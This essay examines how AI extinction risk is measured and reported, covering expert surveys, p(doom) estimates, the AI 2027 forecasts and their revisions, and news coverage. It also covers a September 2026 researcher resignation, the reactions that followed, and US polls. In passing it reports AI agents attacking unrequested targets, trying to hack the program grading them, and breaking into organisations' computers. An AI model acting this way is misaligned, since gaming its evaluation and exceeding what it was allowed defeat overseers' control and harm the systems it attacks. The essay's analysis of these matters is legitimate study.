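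Answers to the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment without a time limit were spread out, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as if researchers had agreed on it. The article also left out disempowerment and said that AI would "become uncontrollable", although the question about losing control was a different one, with a median of 10%. IFLScience called the 5% figure the mean, though it was less than a third of the actual mean. In TIME, Pillay (2024) correctly reported that a majority gave at least a 5% chance, but also wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the next wave of the survey, more than a quarter did not say it needed more priority.

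Not all of these mistakes exaggerated the danger. The most common one was leaving out the second half of the question. Grace thinks many respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, and warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

### Who answers

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it "negligible". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that poll and report their own, from 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate how this would turn out for humanity in the long run.

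| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

The average over all respondents was 18%, but the first group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so those respondents knew who was asking. The 18% figure mostly reflects the kind of person who attends such events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an even clearer case. Before the event, an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers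 in 2023.

AI Impacts' sample is much better than these, but 85% of the people it invited in 2023 did not answer. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. If 20 out of 100 researchers are worried, and 30% of the worried ones and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets six worried answers and eight unworried ones. It would then report that 43% of the field is worried, when the true figure is 20%.

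Grace has a good reply to the suggestion that activists produced the 5% median in the 2023 survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, and people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire because of it. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest. Some of the known biases also lower the estimates. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, but gave higher probabilities when they did. The reply is weaker for the mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

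Critics have also attacked the question itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that such talk distracts from urgent present harms. Grace answered that at least one survey ought to find out whether researchers believe the risk is real. Of van Erven's two complaints, only the one about vagueness affects whether the results are accurate, since two people who both answer 10% may be imagining quite different events.

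The most troubling evidence about the percentages themselves comes from an experiment that Grace discusses. Researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to express the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. Grace points out that someone who meant a tiny number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that the effect has been found only once. Both points are fair, but if a change of format can move people's answers that far, they probably had no settled estimate to report, and it isn't obvious which format produces better estimates.

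### What a p(doom) is

The same difficulties apply to a p(doom), which is only one person's degree of belief. The term began as insiders' slang but had reached mainstream news by September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher gave the estimate reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) noted that questions about p(doom) were increasing.

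*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for well-known people, and Alexander gives several more. The two sets do not always match.

| Person | Figure listed in 2025 | Alexander's figure, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | – |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | – | about 80% that AI kills everyone |
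| Paul Christiano | 46% | "50/50", shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | – |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 10–50% |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | no figure; not worried |

The speakers on the list did not agree on what they were estimating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. Kokotajlo's figure is for everyone dying, and Christiano's covers the period after AI reaches human level. Most of the others appear without a date or condition.

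A p(doom) estimate can depend more on an unstated condition, such as whether governments will agree to a pause, than on anything else. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two rivals developing advanced AI. In its baseline version, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if they race, 6.7% if both observe a 24-month pause and 2.3% if the pause lasts 36 months. Someone who believed every assumption in the model could give a p(doom) of 80% or of 2%, depending on what they expected governments to do. The results also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the period of fastest progress lasts 36 months instead of 18, the probability of catastrophe with a 24-month pause rises from 6.7% to 26.1%.

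No one can check a p(doom) against a track record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, people can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would survive to check the forecast. Accurate forecasts on other questions, such as when an AI will pass a certain test, are some evidence of good judgement, but they do not show that the forecaster understands what a superintelligence would do.

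Repetition can make a survey estimate look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the results of putting AI Impacts' survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their estimates were about 10%. Kauk thinks this figure probably reflects the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. A chatbot's answer may therefore not be independent evidence for the experts' estimate.

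### Why give a number anyway

Grace gives two reasons why even unreliable expert guesses are useful. First, they can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, governments have to guess anyway. A minister who decides to speed up a technology is betting that its dangers are small, even without putting a figure on them, and thousands of fairly well-informed guesses are probably better than one unstated guess.

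The first reason is stronger. A survey can refute the claim that no expert is worried by showing that many experts give the risk a serious probability. The AI Impacts results show this under every wording of the question, whether the median is 5% or 10%. The second reason justifies asking experts, but it doesn't make their numbers precise enough for a cost-benefit calculation. A policy that looks worthwhile if the risk is 10% may look absurd if it is 0.001%, and the "1 in X" experiment suggests that answers can differ by even more.

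Numbers can also expose a disagreement that vague words would hide. Yampolskiy and LeCun might both say that AI "carries risks", but their p(doom) estimates, 99.9% and under 0.01%, can't both be right. The estimates don't explain why the two men differ. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) investigated the reasons by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but they differed over how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Disputes about existential risk among the podcast's guests also came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from values. The guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding suggests that speakers who give a p(doom) should also state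 the two or three beliefs that produce it.

Some surveys ask about decisions rather than probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of American national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, supported that survey. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Lawmakers can use such answers more easily than a median estimate of 5%, but the answers mix judgements about how great the danger is with judgements about how much danger is acceptable.

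### AI 2027 and its moving dates

Timeline forecasts have an advantage over p(doom) estimates because they can be checked when the predicted date arrives. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a forecast in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date might have taken that forecast for a "basically reasonable history" of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after he wrote the forecast. He left in 2024 and recruited a team, including the prize-winning forecaster Eli Lifland, to write the sequel, AI 2027.

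The AI Futures Project team works forward step by step, estimating when AI will reach each milestone and what companies and governments would do next. According to the wiki profile *AI Futures Project*, the team also runs tabletop exercises in which people from universities, technology and public policy play out a scenario. In the published scenario, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence within 2027. This gave readers a story with dates, which is much easier to remember than a probability distribution.

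Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's list of publications. The invitation to testify shows that at least some politicians wanted to hear more, though not that the senators believed the forecast.

By then the dates had moved several times.

| Date | What the authors published | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
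| April 2025 | AI 2027 | Superintelligence arrives in 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | A new forecasting model | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | A grading of the 2025 predictions | Measured progress is at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | A quarterly update | The automated-coder median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Another update, with new methods | Timelines get slightly shorter |
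| November 2026 | An urgent update | A "superhuman AI researcher" is likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) distinguishes an automated coder from a superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which the company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

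Until the autumn, the evidence suggested that the scenario had been somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave a preliminary estimate of 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but these were specific enough for others to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) attributes the August revision partly to a change of method. The forecasters had been extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and had never been sure what length would amount to full automation. They added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI was speeding up their programmers.

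The November change was much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from those figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors. Much of the change rests on a rough estimate about one company, so the next update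 could easily go the other way.

In January 2026, after the new model gave later dates, the authors published a correction to news coverage of the revisions. Longterm Wiki's summary, *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, says that news organisations had misrepresented the change and that the authors had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. Headlines have room for only one year, which makes a shift in the odds look like a retraction. But a forecaster whose median is late 2029 still sees an even chance of an earlier date, and may still consider 2027 quite likely.

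The authors share some of the blame, because they named a scenario after a year they were unsure of. They did something similar in November, when they used the title of their update to announce that the intelligence explosion looked like happening "in 2027 After All" but left the condition about a deliberate slowdown to the text.

### Crying wolf

A common objection to dated warnings is that people will stop listening when the date passes and nothing happens. Past forecasts give this objection some support. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are made. In their own survey, the median date for machines that could do most jobs was 2040, then 27 or 28 years away. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who were asked a more demanding question, gave a date 24 years away. The 2022 survey breaks the pattern, with a date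 nearly four decades away, but a sceptic could reasonably complain that the predicted date keeps receding.

The evidence from 2026 on whether missed or revised forecasts damage forecasters' credibility is only indirect, and it shows no obvious loss. The AI Futures Project's move to later dates was in the news in January, and a Senate subcommittee still heard Kokotajlo in September. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that in five national polls during the year, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But most of those people had probably never heard of AI 2027, and AI systems had broken into several organisations' computers that summer, so public worry could have grown even while trust in the forecasters fell. A randomised experiment could test the effect directly by telling only some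 people about a missed or revised forecast and then comparing how much each group trusts the forecaster's next warning.

Hendrix also quotes President Trump, who rejected a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He did not cite missed predictions as a reason. One politician's remark can't settle the matter, but it fits the earlier replies of Cruz and Vance, who also talked about competition.

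Comparing a careful forecaster to the boy who cried wolf is unfair in one respect. The boy said there was a wolf when there wasn't one, but a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 will not have been wrong if no catastrophe occurs, and should change the date when new evidence comes in. However, people who heard only "AI will kill us by 2030" will judge the forecaster by that claim, so anyone stating a date has a practical reason to give the odds in the same sentence.

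## News and social media, and the warnings of September 2026

Most people who hear about a blackmailing chatbot or a forecast of catastrophe hear about it through the news or social media. Researchers measure this coverage by content analysis, which turns thousands of articles into counts. They choose the outlets and dates, collect the articles that contain certain keywords, and write a codebook, which lists categories and the rules for applying them. Coders, who may be people or language models, record which categories each article belongs in, and the researchers check a sample of the coding. These choices affect the result. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses an article that mentions only ChatGPT, and researchers can't count extinction stories if their codebook has no category for them.

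### AI risk in the news, 2018 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They took their 40 keywords from New York Times articles and a database of AI failures. They found 178,172 links to suitable outlets in an index of world news, but could collect only 31,252 articles because of paywalls and dead pages. Their sample therefore represents news that people can read for free.

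GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified the harms in each article and sorted them into seven categories from an existing catalogue of AI risks. The researchers sorted 300 of the harms by hand, and the model's agreement with them was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. About 40% of the articles described at least one harm. The table shows what share of those articles covered each of five categories. One article could count in several columns.

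| Country | Economy, society and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation | Safety failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% | under 20% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% | under 20% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | under 20% |
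| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% | under 20% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% | 21.4% |

In South Africa and the United States, the most common subject was damage to the economy, society or the environment. In the other four countries, it was malicious use of AI.

Existential risk has no column because the researchers did not count it separately. Most stories about it would fall under safety failures, along with stories about chatbots whose guardrails break easily. In the United States, a fifth of the articles that mentioned a harm were in that category. If American outlets mentioned harms about as often as outlets in the whole sample, that is roughly 8% of all their articles about AI. The share about extinction or loss of control was presumably smaller, perhaps much smaller, though a few such stories may have been counted in other categories, such as the use of AI to make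 biological weapons.

Coverage also varied with the outlets' politics. Allaham and colleagues grouped 7,893 American articles by outlet, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use more than left-wing ones did (43.1% of articles against 36.2%) and also discrimination (36.1% against 24.9%), though they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They covered economic and environmental harm less (25.7% against 36.7%). When covering safety failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about systems that work badly, and right-wing outlets about systems powerful enough to cause mass harm or "annihilat[e] humankind". This last contrast rests on quoted examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

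Counts of this kind don't show how people make sense of what they read. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied this in *Method, Mind, and Morality* by combining text analysis with interviews. They used a program to group millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts by meaning, then read the most typical texts in each group. They also asked AI professionals about the topics they found, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation.

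People in this material disagreed about whether developers design AI systems or the systems' abilities simply emerge from more computing power, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. The professionals also had trouble keeping up with the news, explaining AI to colleagues and family, and deciding who was responsible for its effects. The study was designed to build a theory rather than test one, so it is better evidence of what people argue about than of how often they argue about it.

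Anthis and colleagues conclude that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on frames they already know. Someone who wants to slow AI down a little may sound to most listeners like someone who wants to stop it.

Newspapers reported fears of losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. A study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, cited by Anthis and colleagues, found growing concern about loss of control as well as growing hopes for uses such as healthcare. The data in the two recent studies end in 2024, two years before the warning that drew by far the most attention.

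### Seven posts on 8 September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a thread of seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

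Coxon was more specific in the rest of the thread. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though, as Stanciuc points out, he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog (paddo, 2026), quotes his suggestion that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

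In a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that many executives toned down their language for the press while admitting their fear in private.

The accusation got far more views than the argument. By about 10 September, the first post had more than 100 million views, and the one about what AI developers believe had 24 million. The first post reached 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September. X counts views rather than people, so these figures don't show how many people read the posts.

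Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that efforts to find one were not clearly on track.

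Other colleagues backed Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". The companies were less forthcoming. paddo reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and that OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

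The dates soon became muddled. Coxon had described a belief about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, whereas Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. paddo's summary says Hubinger put extinction "at over 10% this decade", which applies the same odds to less than half the time. The celebrity news site TMZ also introduced robots in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), which appeared on 11 September, three days after a thread about self-improving software.

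By then Coxon had also suggested to Anderson Cooper on television that humanity might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, thought this was absurd. Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that end-of-the-world fantasies had made it harder to deal with the harms AI already causes. He still found the thread valuable as testimony, because Coxon was in a position to know what people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought. But he wrote that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise, and that the media rarely distinguished between the two kinds of claim.

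The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied more rudely, expressing surprise that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon had indeed joined Anthropic only recently, but Bremmer didn't mention Coxon's more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A fairer criticism would have been that Coxon had worked on making models more capable, not on alignment. Hubinger does work on alignment, so his reply partly made up for Coxon's lack of experience in that field, although his 10% is a personal estimate with the same weaknesses as any other p(doom).

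### Agreement from the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which, by his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

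Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

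Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study, so it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said that current models offered plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it depends on companies using the extra time for alignment research, as he recognises.

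paddo compared the thread with the essay and concluded that the two men agreed only about the diagnosis. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon objected to private companies making the decision, and Amodei's first step left Anthropic in charge of its own pace, with evaluators watching. The choice of danger also differed. A botnet that costs hundreds of billions of dollars is much less frightening than everyone dying, and Coxon had said that executives softened their language in public. But a forecast about botnets in 6 to 12 months is also easier to defend, and readers will be able to check it.

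Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Their support committed them to very little, since nobody had yet set a pace. Karpf, a media scholar, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's objection has force even if Amodei is sincere, because Amodei still has to answer to investors. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation.

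### Senators and the president

Politicians reacted faster than they had to any earlier resignation. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", though paddo reports that he said this about the thread, which would be a weaker statement. The change of tone was striking because Cruz had earlier answered calls for regulation by talking about the race with China, but the remark did not commit him to voting for regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

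The replies of Coxon's colleagues became part of the political coverage. The Otago Daily Times headline *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction* refers to "researchers" in the plural but omits that the first of them had just resigned.

President Trump responded on Truth Social on Monday 14 September, writing "I am the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He said the hoax was the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared it to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed. The post was one of a burst that day, in which Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). People who study the companies ask the same question, and self-interest is one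 possible answer, but the answer has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that a week later, on 21 September, Trump again insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon. Talking about robots made the fear easier to mock, but Coxon and Amodei were worried about software that improves itself and breaks into computers, which doesn't require robots. Amodei had also tried to take a position between halting and racing, which Anthis and colleagues would expect to be difficult to maintain. Trump's promise to "hit the gas" makes sense as a reply to someone who wants to halt AI development.

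Cruz and Trump belong to the same party, so partisanship alone can't explain the reactions. The examples from right-wing outlets in 2022–24 suggest that the American right already had an audience for talk of AI catastrophe. It also had politicians who thought slowing AI in any way would help China.

### The backlash

Coxon's opponents also attacked him personally. On 10 September, Marcus complained that people apparently on the right had spread lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and that one thread portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. The attacks soon spread to safety groups in general. Tyler Johnston collected the attacks over the following weeks and published the results on 25 September.

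For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to gather more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of all nine had long circulated, but each became much more common straight after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks METR probably became a target because Amodei's essay named it as a suitable evaluator.

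Much of the posting came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives who work for the industry. Johnston names the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, as well as the *All-In* podcast and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the advocacy. But several of the busiest critics, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known connection to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype, as does the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

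Johnston has a stake in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so the accounts he studied were attacking his own side. He admits that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism, but he concludes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

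Johnston's evidence shows that many accounts made similar points at about the same time, and that some of them had a financial or political reason to do so. It doesn't show that anyone organised them. A resignation with more than 100 million views would give every opponent of regulation something to respond to on the same day, so they could have made similar points without consulting each other. His method is also biased, because he searched for the phrases that critics of AI safety use and so was bound to find accounts that used them. To know whether those accounts dominated the conversation, he would need a sample of all posts about AI that month, including those supporting Coxon.

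Shared instructions, payments for particular posts, or identical wording from accounts that claimed to be independent would be stronger evidence of coordination. Industry ties are a reason to look for such evidence. Johnston is suitably cautious in his subtitle, which refers to "various signs" that "suggest an industry push", but in the article he calls the backlash "a concerted messaging campaign".

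Critics of the safety groups make the same inference in the other direction. The philosopher Émile Torres considers talk of extinction by AI part of a dangerous ideology. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) describes "what appears to be a coordinated effort" by believers in that ideology to publicise the resignation. There is at least some evidence of planning. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts specialising in AI policy had shared the thread within 15 minutes. Somebody must have told the newspaper in advance, but people who resign in protest often talk to a journalist first, and three quick shares don't show who else knew. Neither Torres nor Johnston has shown that a campaign created the reaction.

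The backlash may have influenced the government. Johnston thinks it was working, and points out that the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time of Trump's posts about a hoax. The White House had therefore joined in, but the backlash may not have changed anyone's mind there, since Trump's administration had opposed restrictions on AI long before Coxon resigned.

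### Why this warning travelled

More eminent people had already said much the same thing. Lichtenberg lists several earlier warnings from inside the leading companies.

| Date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the risk | – |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
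| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in two days |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | – |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | 173 million by 25 September |

Coxon's standing can't explain the difference, since Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Leike left around the same time as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. paddo thinks the replies mattered more than the thread. After earlier resignations the companies' staff had mostly kept quiet, but this time the head of alignment science agreed in public and gave a number. Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator who had criticised Clark's testimony, called it a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing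 so, making it easier for more people to follow. The organisers of the one-sentence statement in 2023 had hoped their list of names would have a similar effect.

The timing fits this explanation, because Hubinger replied early enough to have helped the thread spread. But the July letter counts against it. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed that letter, so the public could already have known that senior insiders were worried, yet it attracted far less attention. Perhaps the wording made the difference, since "AI could kill all humans" is easier for non-specialists to understand than "deliberately pacing" AI development.

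The events of the summer are another possible cause. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how Anthropic discovered in the spring that a new model could hack as well as a national government. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and were breaking into other companies by July, and in August outsiders learned that the break-ins were much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest in presenting the year as vindicating their book, but Amodei, whose company sells AI, cited the same break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Leike had no comparable incident to cite when he resigned in 2024.

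Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, likewise argues that the message was old and that people were now "scared enough to believe it". This explanation is plausible, but it would be circular if the only evidence that people were ready for the message were that it spread. The summer's incidents give it some independent support. A poll that Johnston cites found that the salience of AI rose more in a week than it had in the past year, but that is evidence of how the episode affected public attention, not of why the thread spread.

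Some lawmakers could respond within two days because they had already thought about the subject. Representative Brad Sherman had held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress in January, and Sanders had written to three AI companies in August about models escaping control. These efforts do less to explain the view count of Coxon's post, since most of the people who saw it had probably never heard of them.

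The thread had already passed 100 million views when Amodei published his essay, and it had 169 million before Trump first wrote about a hoax. Over the next twelve days it gained only about 4 million more. Trump and the critics Johnston studied may have kept AI risk in the news, but they did little to spread the original post.

The September case is also a clear counterexample for campaigners who believed that a mass audience would never pay attention to talk of extinction, or that only a famous scientist could make people listen. It is much less useful for deciding what to copy. The closest comparison is Sharma's resignation, which came from the same company on the same platform only seven months earlier. But much had changed by September: the break-ins had happened, the accusation was more direct, colleagues supported it, and a national newspaper had the story ready.

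Luck may also have played a part, since a few early shares by popular accounts can determine whether a post reaches thousands of people or millions. Lichtenberg's list includes only warnings that people remember. If other employees resigned that year with equally frightening posts that hardly anyone noticed, what Coxon wrote explains less of his success than it seems to.

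## What opinion polls show

In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, pollsters for Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac University all asked Americans whether AI might harm or wipe out humanity. Most respondents were worried, but some had probably given the matter little thought before a pollster raised it, and their answers depended heavily on the wording. These polls and the others below covered only Americans, so they don't show what people in other countries think.

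### How many people expect AI to end humanity

In October 2025, YouGov (2025) polled adults for Yahoo and found that 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future. Jain (2026) reports that in a poll the next summer for the online magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters, about half the YouGov share, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

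In September 2026, the London firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked adults how large they thought the risk was. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. YouGov asked a similar question in 2023.

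| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20,810 adults, 2023 | How concerned are people that AI will "cause the end of the human race"? (partly paraphrased) | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
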